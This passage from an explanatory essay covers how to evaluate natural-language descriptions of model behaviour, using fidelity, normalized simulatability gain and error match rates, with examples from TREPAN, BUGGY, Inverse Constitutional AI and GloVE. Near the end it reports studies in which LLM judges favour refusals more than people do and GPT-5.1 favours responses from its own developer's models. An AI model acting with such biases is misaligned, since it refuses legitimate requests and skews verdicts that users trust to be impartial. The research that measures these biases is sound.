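Suppose that 97 of 100 explanations leak, with an average gain of 30 points, and the other three have no gain. The ordinary average is 29 points, but the adjusted score is 15. The adjustment keeps the leaking explanations from dominating the result, but it gives the other three half the weight, so one more correct prediction among them would raise the score by almost 17 points.

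The adjustment does not carry over directly to task descriptions, because a description is the same for every input, and an executor that saw it without the input could only give the same answer each time. A description can still leak information in other ways, for example by listing answers to the test items or giving a key to hidden labels. Keeping the test items from the describer prevents such a list, and the control that names the classes shows how much a key raises the score.

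### Normalized simulatability gain

A gain of five points means more when the baseline is 90 per cent than when it is 50, because there is less room for improvement. *Normalized simulatability gain* (NSG), which *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* introduces, divides the gain by the largest gain possible:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

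Accuracy here means agreement with the described model's answer (fidelity). An NSG of 1 means the explanation makes every prediction correct, and a negative NSG means it misleads the executor.

The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of related cases. Most pairs came from tables of real or realistic data, such as records of patients who might have heart disease or employees who might leave their job. The two cases in each of these pairs differed in at most two features. The other pairs were dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The described model answered one case and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to the related case, with and without the explanation.

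Explanations from all 18 models raised average accuracy. For Gemma 3 4B, it rose from 70.4 to 81.2 per cent, so the NSG was 10.8 / 29.6, or 36.5 per cent, the highest of any model. The lowest was 11 per cent, for Qwen 3 0.6B. Random variation in the described model's answers limits how high the NSG can go. For Qwen 3 32B, the researchers estimated a ceiling of 77.8 per cent, and the measured NSG was 35.6 per cent.

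NSG divides the gain in accuracy by the room for improvement, but it still depends on the executor. With Qwen3-32B as executor, explanations raised accuracy from 65.0 to 76.9 per cent, an NSG of 34 per cent. With Gemini 3 Flash, they raised it from 79.4 to 84.2 per cent, an NSG of 23 per cent. Part of the improvement came from correcting a bias in the executors. Without explanations, they predicted a changed answer in 17 to 39 per cent of cases where the described model gave the same answer twice. With explanations, this fell to 12 to 20 per cent.

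*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reports a similar pattern on yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised a weaker executor's score by about 30 points and a stronger one's by about 15. Some of this gain may come from the executors answering more often, since they were allowed to give no prediction. Human participants improved only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Yet their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Asking people whether a description helps them is therefore a poor substitute for counting their correct predictions.

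### Explanations written by other models

An explanation might help simply because it gives sensible reasons for an answer, regardless of which model wrote it. To test this, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer.

| Described models | NSG with own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations |
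|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in all five families, by statistically significant margins. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks. They may be right, but the advantage is small. Substitutes written from only the question and the answer delivered about nine-tenths of the gain.

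A substitute description is therefore a more demanding control than no description. To test whether a describer has discovered something particular to a model, an evaluator can ask another model to describe the general task and its likely pitfalls without seeing the described model's answers. If this substitute gives the same gain, the gain is not evidence that the describer discovered anything particular to the model.

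### What a gain leaves unknown

A positive gain shows that the description helped the executor predict the model. It does not show whether it helped with the model's mistakes.

Suppose the described model is right 90 per cent of the time and an executor without a description has 85 per cent fidelity. The executor reproduces none of the model's mistakes and goes wrong on 5.6 per cent of the items that the model gets right. A clear statement of the intended task might eliminate the executor's own errors, raising fidelity to 90 per cent with an error match rate of zero. A description of the model's faults might instead leave those errors in place but enable the executor to reproduce half of the model's mistakes, which would also raise fidelity to 90 per cent. In both cases the gain is five points and the NSG is 33 per cent, which would be near the top of the range for the 18 models.

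Changing the baseline does not resolve this. In an appendix, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* repeats the comparison for the Qwen 3 models with a baseline executor that sees only the new case, not the described model's answer to the original one. Like the main baseline, this one does not use the correct answers. The gains were again positive, but Qwen 3 0.6B went from last place to the largest gain, because it almost always gave the same answer and a single example therefore revealed a lot about it.

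The true labels have other uses in the study, where they ensure a mix of outcomes among the related cases and show how accurate the models were. The models nearly always expressed high or medium confidence, but only about 58 per cent of those answers matched the labels. That left plenty of mismatches on which to measure gains separately, although many may not reflect a fault in the model, since nobody can tell from a few facts about a patient whether a cancer will return.

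For a task with gold labels, the remedy is to calculate the error match rate and the false error rate with and without the description. In the example above, the statement of the task changes only the false error rate, which falls from 5.6 per cent to zero. The description of the faults changes only the error match rate, which rises from zero to 50 per cent. The comparison also shows how much of the final error match rate the executor would have reached without the description.

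### Programs as executors

A program has no opinion about the right answer to 50 − 17. If someone turns description B into code, the result will make the stated mistake every time and no others:

```
def answer(upper, lower):
    if upper % 10 == 0:
        return 10 * (upper // 10 - lower // 10) + lower % 10
    return upper - lower
```

For 50 and 17 this returns 10 × (5 − 1) + 7, or 47. The program always applies the fault, adds no others, and gives the same answers on every run. Running it on a million subtractions takes very little compute. The trees that Craven and Shavlik extracted from neural networks had the same advantages, as did the code that Pres and colleagues used to compare stated coin probabilities with a model's sequences.

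When a program returns nothing without a description, running it without one gives no useful baseline. The natural comparison is with a program for the intended task, whose fidelity equals the model's accuracy. In the example, B's program scores 95 per cent and A's scores 90, and the difference comes entirely from the descriptions as coded.

The main drawback is that someone has to translate the description into a program. If a language model does this, its prior knowledge can interfere again. It might treat the strange rule in B as an error and write code for ordinary subtraction. But the translation happens only once, and a person can inspect the code or test it on a few items whose answers are clear from the description. That is much less work than checking thousands of separate answers from a language model.

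The translator also has to fill in whatever the description leaves out. "The model goes wrong when the upper number ends in 0" does not determine an answer to 50 − 17, and a programmer who chose to copy the lower digit would be adding the most important part of the rule. Two people or models can translate the description independently, without seeing the described model's answers. If their programs disagree, the description is ambiguous or one of the translations is wrong. If the evaluator instead picks the translation that best fits the model's answers, part of the score reflects the translator's choices rather than the description.

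Many descriptions don't translate into ordinary code. "Label a review negative if the praise is sarcastic" requires a judgement about sarcasm, and if a program asks a language model for that judgement, the executor again has prior knowledge. Dividing the work may still help. For the rule "label a review negative if it mentions the price, whatever else it says", a language model can decide whether the review mentions the price, and code can assign the label. The language model then never has to call an enthusiastic review negative, which is where it would be most likely to give its own answer instead of following the rule.

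A program's score also does not show whether people can use the description. A program can apply a rule with forty exceptions as easily as a rule with one, but a person would soon lose track of the exceptions. If the description is meant for people, the evaluator still has to test it with them. Comparing their score with the program's then shows how much of their error comes from the description itself and how much comes from applying it incorrectly.

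## Finding descriptions that capture the model's mistakes

Description B reaches 95 per cent fidelity when a program runs it, but someone first has to write it. Searches for instructions, such as the one by Zhou and colleagues, generate candidates from example pairs and keep the one with the highest score. Both steps normally use correct answers, so they lead towards description A. A researcher who wants a description of the model's behaviour can put the model's answers into the examples, the score or both. For the subtraction model, the likely results are:

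| Answers in the examples | Answers in the score | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | A, which scores 100% |
| Correct | Model's | A, because the describer never sees a mistake and would have to guess B |
| Model's | Correct | A, because B scores only 93% even if the describer proposes it |
| Model's | Model's | B if the describer proposes it, since it scores 95% against A's 90% |

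Changing both gives B a chance, but only if the describer proposes it.

### Why a describer may dismiss the mistakes

The model copies the lower digit on 60 of 1,000 items. Five randomly chosen pairs therefore include at least one such mistake about 27 per cent of the time, and two or more only 3 per cent. A describer that sees four correct subtractions and 50 − 17 = 47 can reasonably take the last one for a typo.

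A calculation with invented figures shows how reasonable this can be. Suppose the describer rates A as 10,000 times more likely than B as a task someone would set. It also estimates that 2 per cent of answers contain a typing error, and that one in 50 of those errors would give 47. The pair 50 − 17 = 47 then has a probability of 0.0004 under A and about 0.98 under B. The pair is 2,450 times as probable under B, but A is still about four times as likely overall. A second pair of the same kind would make B about 600 times as likely as A.

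People do dismiss regular mistakes in this way. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher believed for much of a school year that his arithmetic errors were random, as did the researchers at first. In fact, whenever a column added up to ten or more, he wrote down the digit to be carried and forgot the units digit. For 2975 + 1828 he gave 3191 instead of 4803. That sum came from a word problem, and the teacher, who saw only the answer, concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well.

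For language models the evidence is less direct. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, worked with recorded preferences, where an annotator has chosen the better of two responses to a prompt. They searched for a *constitution*, a short list of principles such as "select the more polite output", from which a language model could reconstruct the choices. Formally, they looked for the constitution c that maximises

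agreement(recorded choices, choices reconstructed from c), with at most n principles in c

The describer receives one pair of responses at a time, with the recorded choice, and proposes principles that would explain that choice. The method then groups similar principles, tests one from each group on the recorded choices, and ranks them by the number of correct predictions minus the number of incorrect ones. The method therefore uses the recorded choices both to generate principles and to score them.

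In one experiment, Findeis and colleagues reversed all the choices, so that the worse response counted as preferred. GPT-4o wrote constitutions from 65 reversed pairs and applied them to 65 new ones, matching 66 per cent of the reversed choices on average. Without a constitution it matched 27 per cent. A language model can therefore describe preferences that run against its own, at least when every example reflects them. Simply reversing GPT-4o's usual choices would have matched 73 per cent, so it did this imperfectly.

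When the researchers removed the testing and filtering steps, performance on reversed data was no better than chance, so showing the describer the unusual choices was not enough without a score that selected for them. This is only weak evidence that the describer disregarded those choices, because the executor may also have contributed to the failure. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed data even with the constitutions that had worked for GPT-4o. The experiment also reversed every choice, so it doesn't show how a describer treats a mistake that appears in 6 per cent of the examples.

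A search can discard the description of a rare fault even after the describer has found it. By default, Findeis and colleagues discard principles relevant to less than 10 per cent of the data, because very specific principles may not generalise. The rule for zeros changes the answer to 7 per cent of the subtractions, so a similar threshold could remove the part of B that distinguishes it from A.

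### Choosing examples, questions and scores

The simplest remedy is to show the describer many more mistakes than a random sample would contain, each with the correct answer next to the model's. This makes it clear that the model's answers are wrong and that the description should explain them.

The describer also needs items that the model gets right. Consider the rule "In each column, subtract the smaller digit from the larger". For 50 − 17 this gives 7 − 0 = 7 in the units place and 5 − 1 = 4 in the tens place, or 47. The rule reproduces all 60 copying mistakes, so those mistakes alone cannot distinguish it from B. It is also a common error among pupils, so it is a natural guess. One correct answer from the model, 64 − 28 = 36, rules it out because the rule gives 44.

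The most informative correct answers are to problems that closely resemble the ones the model gets wrong. If the model incorrectly answers 47 for 50 − 17 but correctly answers 34 for 51 − 17, the describer can see that the zero matters. A researcher can produce such pairs by changing one digit of a failed problem at a time and asking the model again.

Asking the describer "What was the instruction?" invites it to state the intended task. A better question gives the intended task, then asks under what conditions the model departs from it and what the model answers when it does. The question needs to ask for both because C gets the condition right but the answer wrong. The describer should also be allowed to leave mistakes unexplained. The subtraction model makes 40 scattered mistakes that follow no rule, and a describer required to explain them would have to invent one.

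The score can then favour candidates that reproduce mistakes. One method sets a limit on the false error rate and chooses the candidate within that limit that has the highest error match rate. A limit of 5 per cent excludes the smaller-from-larger rule, which gives a wrong answer on roughly a third of the subtractions that the model gets right. B has a false error rate of 1.1 per cent and the highest error match rate of the remaining candidates, at 60 per cent. The method would also choose B in the variation where the model copies the digit on only 30 of the 70 zero items, although A has higher fidelity there.

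If the description should also predict the model's answers better than a plain statement of the task does, the limit on the false error rate has to depend on the model's accuracy. For example, if the model is right 90 per cent of the time and the description reproduces 60 per cent of the model's mistakes, the false error rate must stay below 6.7 per cent.

### Overfitting to the mistakes

A search that rewards matching mistakes also rewards memorising them. If the describer sees all 100 of the subtraction model's mistakes and lists them as exceptions, the description has an error match rate of 100 per cent, a false error rate of 0 and perfect fidelity on the original 1,000 items. But on new items it gives the same answers as A and reproduces none of the model's mistakes.

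Detecting this requires testing the description against mistakes on items the describer has not seen. Only 4,095 subtractions of one two-digit number from another give a non-negative answer, so a new random sample of 1,000 would repeat about 244 of the original items. If the model makes the same mistakes each time, the list would reproduce about a quarter of the mistakes in the new sample.

Choosing among many candidate descriptions can also cause overfitting, even if the describer never sees the mistakes used to choose. Suppose 100 candidates would each match 10 per cent of the model's mistakes by luck, independently. If the search scores them on 20 mistakes, there is about a two-in-three chance that the best one will match at least six, an apparent rate of 30 per cent or more. The researcher therefore needs separate sets of mistakes for the describer, the selection and the final score.

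With little data this may be impossible. Findeis and colleagues wrote constitutions for two users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare responses from language models. The users had recorded only 9 and 12 choices, too few to set any aside for a test. Each constitution improved agreement with its own user's choices but transferred poorly to the other user's. That could mean that the users have different tastes, as the researchers conclude, but the result would be the same if the constitutions were partly overfitted to the choices.

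A length limit makes memorising harder. A limit of 50 words would allow B, which takes 22, but would leave room for only about ten listed mistakes. Findeis and colleagues limit the number of principles for a similar reason. They want a constitution that compresses the data, and they accept that it will fail to reconstruct some choices. A short description can still overfit, for example by linking the mistakes to the number 17 because it appears in several of them, so the held-out items are still needed.

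### Searching a catalogue of faults

The oldest of these methods gives the describer a list of faults to consider, which avoids the problem of its sensible expectations. Brown and colleagues broke addition and subtraction into small procedures, such as finding the difference in a column or borrowing from the next one. They linked these procedures in a network and wrote an average of two or three faulty versions of each.

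The input is a pupil's answers to a set of problems. The program replaces a correct procedure with a faulty one, works through the same problems, and checks whether its answers match the pupil's. It also tries combinations of faults. In 1977, running all the single and combined faults the researchers considered took about two seconds of computing time. The target is the pupil's own answers. The executor is a program, so each fault has exact consequences. For 15300 − 9522, the researchers list more than twenty wrong answers that different faults produce.

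They also used the network in a game for teachers, called BUGGY, in which the computer played a pupil with a hidden fault. In one session, a team saw that the pupil answered 13 to 17 + 5. After trying two similar sums, they concluded that the pupil was adding the carried digit to the units digit of the same column. This rule fit every answer they had seen, but it failed on the first new sum the game tested them on, 21 + 39. Their rule gives 51, but the pupil answered 15. When they tried larger numbers, the pupil answered 21 to 51 + 1707. Adding all the digits in each sum gives all three answers.

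The team had overfitted to a few similar examples. BUGGY's test was designed to catch this. The program tried to choose three problems that would show the fault and two that would not, and teachers passed only if they gave the pupil's answer to all five. A description of a language model needs to be tested on the same mixture of held-out mistakes and held-out correct answers.

Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, applied an even stricter standard to real pupils. They accepted that a fault existed only if it reproduced every answer a pupil gave on a test, including the exact digits of the wrong ones. Such a fault had an error match rate of 100 per cent and a false error rate of 0 on that test. They treated other errors as possible slips, or unintended actions. By then the group was finding only a few new faults.

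The standard suits short tests and pupils who make consistent mistakes. Description B captures a real fault, but it would fail the standard on the 1,000 subtractions because of the 40 scattered mistakes and the ten items with zeros that the model gets right. A researcher studying a language model usually has to accept a partial match.

A catalogue also limits the search because, as Brown and VanLehn acknowledge, these programs can explain errors only as combinations of faults that someone has already specified. When no fault fitted, the researchers studied the answers by hand and added a new one if they found a pattern. *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics* (Feldman, Cho and colleagues, 2018) instead presents a system that infers from pupils' answers how they have combined basic skills incorrectly. Using a language model to write the descriptions also removes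 the limit, because it can propose any rule it can put into words, but this brings back the bias towards tasks that make sense.

*Repair Theory* suggests predicting the faults as a middle course. In this theory, a pupil who is missing part of a procedure gets stuck at some step, such as taking 1 away from 0, and improvises to continue. The theory generates faults by combining possible gaps with possible improvisations, but it has to avoid generating faults so absurd that experts agree no pupil would show them. A researcher could give a describer a similar list of likely faults, but a list based on pupils might mislead it, since language models don't learn subtraction in school and may fail in other ways.

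Faults can also change. VanLehn reports in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences* that pupils sometimes replace one fault with another within a short time, which he calls *bug migration*. A fixed version of a language model doesn't learn between tests, but its developer may replace it, so the mistakes used to write a description and those used to test it should come from the same version with the same settings.

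### Asking the model for more answers

BUGGY's diagnosis starts from the answers a pupil has already given. Someone who can query the model being described can collect more evidence wherever the description is weakest, as TREPAN does when it builds a decision tree.

The input to TREPAN is a trained neural network and its training examples. Craven and Shavlik first discard the correct labels and have the network label the examples itself, so the tree never learns from the correct answers. TREPAN then repeatedly picks a branch of the tree to extend. It gives priority to the branch with the highest value of

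reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of all inputs that arrive at the branch and fidelity is how often the tree agrees with the network there. The product is the share of all inputs on which that branch gets the network's answer wrong.

For description A, the formula would rank the 70 zero items above the other 930, because A fails to match the model on most of them. The zero items are 7 per cent of the total and A fails on 60 of them, so the product is 0.07 × 60/70 = 0.06. A fails on 40 of the other 930 items, so their product is 0.93 × 40/930 = 0.04.

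TREPAN uses at least 1,000 inputs to choose how to split a branch. If too few training examples reach the branch, it generates new inputs that satisfy the branch's conditions and has the network label them. This addresses the shortage of mistakes, because collecting 100 copying mistakes would take about 1,670 random subtractions but only about 117 whose upper number ends in 0 and whose lower number doesn't.

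The method still needs a broad sample to find where to generate more inputs. The generated inputs can also be unrealistic, because TREPAN draws each feature's value separately, without accounting for how features vary together in real data.

In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik allowed each tree at most 15 internal nodes, the points where a tree tests an input, and the average sizes ranged from 9.2 to 11.8. On the task of recognising protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's trees had 10 internal nodes on average, while a conventional algorithm trained on the correct labels produced trees with 155. However, TREPAN looks for disagreements of any kind and gives no extra weight to the network's mistakes.

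### Condensing explanations of single decisions

Decision trees work well on tables of features, but a language model's input is text. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) introduces GloVE, a method for describing *LLM judges*, which are language models that evaluate text. The paper studies two judges, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, which label prompts as harmful or harmless.

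The method first explains single decisions. For example, the judge wrongly labels the question "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" as harmful. A second language model proposes reasons for each possible label. The LIME method then finds the words that most influenced the judge, here "cut off" for harmful and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless. A verifier, also a language model, removes any reason that these words don't support. The result is a rule that labels the question harmful because of cutting off heads and distressing imagery, despite the culinary context and the genuine inquiry.

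GloVE then combines the rules. It groups similar reasons, has a language model suggest common labels for each group, and keeps the label that follows from the most reasons in that group. After several rounds, it returns general rules that still have a "because" side and a "despite" side.

This format works well for describing mistakes because the "despite" side records considerations that the judge failed to act on. But merging similar reasons can lose details. If "cutting off heads" becomes "violence", the rule no longer shows which words misled the judge. GloVE checks that each label follows from the reasons it replaces, but it doesn't check that the finished rules predict the judge's decisions. The judge's answers guide the explanations, but the researchers measure agreement with the judge only afterwards.

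They measured the rules' fidelity on seven datasets and compared it with that of GELPE, an earlier method that builds a decision tree from influential words. The results, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | Granite Guardian, GloVE | Granite Guardian, GELPE | LlamaGuard, GloVE | LlamaGuard, GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 88 | 61 | 93 | 97 |
| BeaverTails | 71 | 71 | 73 | 73 |
| HarmBench | 98 | 34 | 97 | 99 |
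| OpenAIMod | 83 | 71 | 57 | 68 |
| SafeRLHF | 84 | 56 | 70 | 61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 95 | 22 | 97 | 99 |
| XSTest | 74 | 52 | 60 | 63 |

GloVE did better than GELPE on six of the seven datasets for Granite Guardian, but on only one for LlamaGuard. Small differences between the two methods mean little, because GloVE's own scores vary. Its fidelity to Granite Guardian on OpenAIMod was 83 per cent in this comparison and 74 per cent in a later one. Some high scores are also easy to achieve. SimpleSafetyTests consists of harmful requests, so a rule that labelled every prompt harmful would match a competent judge nearly every time.

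Gajcin and colleagues report no separate score for the judges' mistakes, but their other measure, *performance degradation*, makes it possible to work out part of one. It is the judge's accuracy minus the rules' accuracy. For LlamaGuard on OpenAIMod it was −6 points, so the rules were more accurate than the judge. The rules and the judge disagreed on 43 per cent of prompts. Because there are only two possible labels, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The rules must therefore have been right and the judge wrong on about 24.5 per cent of all prompts, and the reverse on about 18.5 per cent. This means the rules failed to reproduce the judge's mistakes on about a quarter of all prompts, a much larger share than the six-point difference in accuracy.

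The researchers also tested the rules on 18 people from their own organisation, half of whom saw GloVE's explanations and half GELPE's. Each person predicted the judge's label for ten XSTest prompts. The GloVE group was right 60 per cent of the time and the GELPE group 58 per cent, not a significant difference. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and the study had no group without explanations. GloVE received higher satisfaction ratings on every question, but only the difference in perceived usefulness was significant (p = 0.04).

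Gajcin and colleagues conclude that participants struggled to understand the rules. The rules themselves may also have been part of the problem, because they matched one judge on only 74 per cent of XSTest prompts and the other on only 60 per cent. Even someone who applied them perfectly would often have been wrong.

### Recovering known preferences

Judges often make choices that have no correct answer, such as which of two pieces of advice is better. A description can still explain the recorded choices, but there are no mistakes to match. The best test of the search is then whether it recovers preferences researchers already know about.

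Findeis and colleagues created such data. In one dataset, the recorded choices followed three arbitrary rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. In another, they favoured false, useless and impolite answers. Each dataset had 30 pairs. The constitutions often closely matched the hidden rules, and on both datasets they improved GPT-3.5-Turbo's agreement with the recorded choices. But each rule accounted for a third of the pairs, so the test was much easier than finding a fault that affects 6 per cent of the answers.

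They then looked for biases in real preferences. The method generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, and the researchers tested those that looked like biases on about 13,000 pairs. The principle "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" predicted 57 to 58 per cent of the choices to which it applied on two datasets, but only 52 per cent on a third. This agrees with earlier findings that annotators tend to favour long answers. A principle favouring numbered lists predicted 62 to 73 per cent, but applied to fewer pairs. The researchers point out that a principle can predict choices without being the reason for them.

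In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) studied the preferences of three LLM judges, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. They removed prompts with an objectively correct answer, because correctness would have dominated the choices. This left 27,734 pairs of responses, which people had also compared.

Their main method represents each response as a list of numbers and trains a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that breaks the difference between two responses into a few active features out of 32. GPT-5.1 described each feature based on the five pairs where that feature was strongest. Another model used the description to pick which response in each of 100 new pairs showed the feature more. A description passed if its picks were significantly related to the feature's values, and 18 of the 32 passed.

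This method finds features without using the judges' choices. The researchers then estimated how much each feature changed the probability that a judge would prefer a response, controlling for response length. They recovered a known tendency of language models to favour refusals more than people do. The effect of fulfilling an inappropriate or harmful request, instead of refusing it, was about six points lower for GPT-5.1 and Claude than for people.

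They also found evidence that GPT-5.1 favours models from OpenAI, its own developer, preferring their responses 12 points more often than people did. They found this bias by comparing which company's model had written each response, not by using the features. The feature for fulfilling harmful requests was active in about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 preferred OpenAI's response and people did not, which may explain part of the difference.

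Wedgwood and colleagues also tried using the judges' choices in the search, and found that features that predicted the choices better were harder to describe. They measured prediction by the probability that a formula based on the features ranks a random pair of responses in which the judge preferred the second above a random pair in which it preferred the first. Guessing gives 0.5. The autoencoder's features scored 0.61 to 0.66. Features from a network trained to predict the choices scored 0.81 to 0.84, but at most 6 of those 32 had a description that passed the test. These scores are for the numerical features. Nobody asked an executor to predict the judges' choices from the descriptions, so how much of that predictive power the descriptions keep is unknown.

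## Which target suits interpretability and which suits auditing

Wedgwood and colleagues left out prompts with a correct answer because they wanted to describe the judges and not the task. Someone writing a prompt wants to describe the task instead, and an auditor looking for faults needs to know about both the task and the model. One can reasonably argue that a description should match the gold labels, that it should match the model's answers, that an evaluator should report both scores, or that neither score is enough.

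### Matching the correct answers

Gold labels are the obvious target when the question isn't about a model. People who write prompts want correct outputs, so the best prompt is the one that produces the most of them. Gold labels also suit Zhou's first goal, which uses the network only to get an accurate set of rules.

Gold labels are also the right target for finding the rule that connects a dataset's inputs and outputs. A good description then reflects how people labeled the data, including any mistakes, such as marking sarcastic reviews as positive.

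Gold labels are harder to defend as the target for describing a model. The best argument for them is that a model may have learned subtraction and still make occasional mistakes, as people do. If the mistakes fall on different items in each run, they are accidental, and a description of what the model has learned should leave them out, as description A does.

This argument works if the model's most likely answer is correct on every input. The gold label is then always the best fixed prediction, so the description with the highest gold accuracy also has the highest expected fidelity, and the evaluator can use either target. If the subtraction model made only its 40 scattered mistakes, and they fell on different inputs in each run, A would be the best description of both the model and the task. GPT-5 came fairly close to meeting this condition on the law-school questions, where most of its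 wrong first answers differed from the answers it usually gave.

An evaluator cannot check the condition from gold labels alone. They have to see whether the model's wrong answers repeat, and by then they have everything needed to compute fidelity, so using gold labels instead saves no work. Skipping the check is risky because A scores 100 per cent against the gold labels whether or not the model copies the lower digit at zeros.

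Prompt writers can also misread gold accuracy, because it depends on both the prompt and the executor. Suppose the subtraction model is the executor, and it gets 90 per cent of the answers right when simply told to subtract. Adding "When the upper units digit is 0, remember to borrow from the tens" might raise that figure by counteracting this model's fault. But someone who read the improved prompt as a description of subtraction might think that borrowing is mainly about zeros, and someone who read it as a description of the model would expect the model to borrow correctly at zeros without being told, which is the one thing it usually fails to do.

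### Matching the model's answers

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that evaluators should not use human gold labels to judge claims about a model. It distinguishes *plausibility*, which is how convincing people find an explanation, from *faithfulness*, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can have one without the other. For example, a text generator trained on human-written explanations will tend to produce plausible ones, but they may not be faithful.

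Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a prisoner will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the judge believes the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

Jacovi and Goldberg exclude gold labels for two reasons. Researchers need to interpret a model's incorrect predictions as much as its correct ones. Gold labels also bring in people's expectations about what the model should do, which pushes the evaluation back towards plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg exclude human ratings of explanations on similar grounds, since anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

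An explanation can seem better than it is when researchers look only at the correct label. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example using *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that matter to a classifier. For a photograph of a dog, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looked sensible, but the map for "transverse flute" looked almost the same. Rudin complains that researchers often show only the map for the correct label, which gives false confidence in both the explanation and the classifier.

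Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against judging an explanation's faithfulness by whether it helps people with a task. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with these highlights because the more sensible-looking ones accompany correct answers, but they would learn nothing about how the system works.

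The same highlights could also raise a fidelity score, because on a yes-or-no question they would leak the model's answer to an executor who knows the correct answer.

However, fidelity can hide an accurate model's mistakes when it is the only score. The error match rate would reveal them, but it requires gold labels, so Jacovi and Goldberg's guideline seems to forbid it.

Their reasons don't support so strict a rule. The error match rate uses gold labels only to identify the inputs the model gets wrong. On those inputs, a description earns credit for giving the model's answer and none for giving the gold label. People's expectations affect which inputs the evaluator checks, but the target is still the model's own answer. If researchers need to interpret incorrect predictions as well as correct ones, it makes sense to score the incorrect ones separately.

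Fidelity also depends on which inputs the evaluator uses. Bewley points out that for an agent there are at least three options: the situations the original gets into, those its copy gets into, and a selection someone considers interesting. Each can give a different result. For separate questions, such as subtraction problems, the first two are the same because answering one question doesn't change the next.

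In a conversation, each reply influences what the user writes next, so test inputs from other sources can differ from those a chatbot receives in use. An evaluator who wants to predict how the chatbot will behave in use should therefore take test inputs from the chatbot's own conversations. Even these inputs can become a poor sample if people start using the chatbot for something else.

Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful. An explanation simplifies the model's reasoning, so researchers can nearly always find an input on which the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, and they leave the exact measure to later work.

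Fidelity is easy to measure separately for different regions of the input. Descriptions A and B match the subtraction model equally well outside the zero items, but B matches it far better on them. Someone who expects to subtract from round numbers should therefore compare the descriptions on the zero items alone.

### Reporting both scores

An auditor who reports a fault claims that the model behaves in a certain way and that it shouldn't. Fidelity is evidence for the first claim. Without it, the auditor might report description C, which attributes to the model a subtraction error it never makes. The second claim needs a specification of what the model ought to do, because otherwise the auditor can report that the model answers 47 to 50 − 17 but can't call that answer a fault.

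Zhou and Bewley both reject compromises between accuracy and fidelity, and a simple average of gold accuracy and fidelity shows why. Description A averages 95 per cent, B 94 and C 91, so A ranks first even though it mentions no fault.

Reporting the scores separately avoids this problem, and their objection doesn't apply. An audit report could give the model's accuracy (90 per cent) alongside B's gold accuracy (93), fidelity (95), error match rate (60) and false error rate (1.1).

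Gold accuracy means something different here than it does for a prompt. B's 93 per cent means that the fault it describes would affect 7 per cent of items. This is not a defect, because B is supposed to describe wrong answers. B's fidelity is higher than the model's accuracy, so B predicts the model's answers better than the specification does. The last two figures show that B accounts for most of the model's mistakes and predicts few that the model does not make.

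None of the first three figures would be enough alone. Rules can be more accurate than the model they describe and still predict its answers poorly, as with the GloVE rules for LlamaGuard.

Many specifications, however, don't determine a correct answer for each input. For example, "Be encouraging without flattering people" rules out some replies but allows many others. Two auditors might agree about what a model does but disagree about whether it is a fault, and a score can't resolve that disagreement.

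An evaluator concerned that training may have changed the model's answers could replace the gold label h(x) in the error match rate with an earlier version's answer. The rate is then the share of inputs where the description predicts the newer version's answer, counting only inputs on which the two versions differ. This works only when answers fall into categories, such as "praises the work" and "criticises the work". It also can't reveal faults that the earlier version already had.

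### Why matching answers does not reveal the mechanism

This rewrite of description B gives the same answers by a different method: "Subtract the second number from the first, but when the upper units digit is 0, subtract it from the lower units digit without borrowing." For 50 − 17, the rewrite gets the units digit by computing 7 − 0 = 7, while B copies the 7.

The two rules give the same answer to every possible subtraction, so they have the same fidelity and the same score on every measure of mistakes. But the model copies a digit under one rule and subtracts in the wrong direction under the other. A researcher could tell which rule the model follows only with evidence from inside the model or from its behaviour on another task.

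Jacovi and Goldberg note that researchers who treat fidelity as evidence about reasoning assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They call this the *model assumption* and don't claim that it is true.

Half of the assumption is fairly safe. If an exact executor applies a description and its answers differ from the model's by more than random variation, the description doesn't capture how the model works. The other half, that matching answers show the description does capture how the model works, fails for the two subtraction rules. Fidelity can therefore count against a proposed mechanism but can't establish one.

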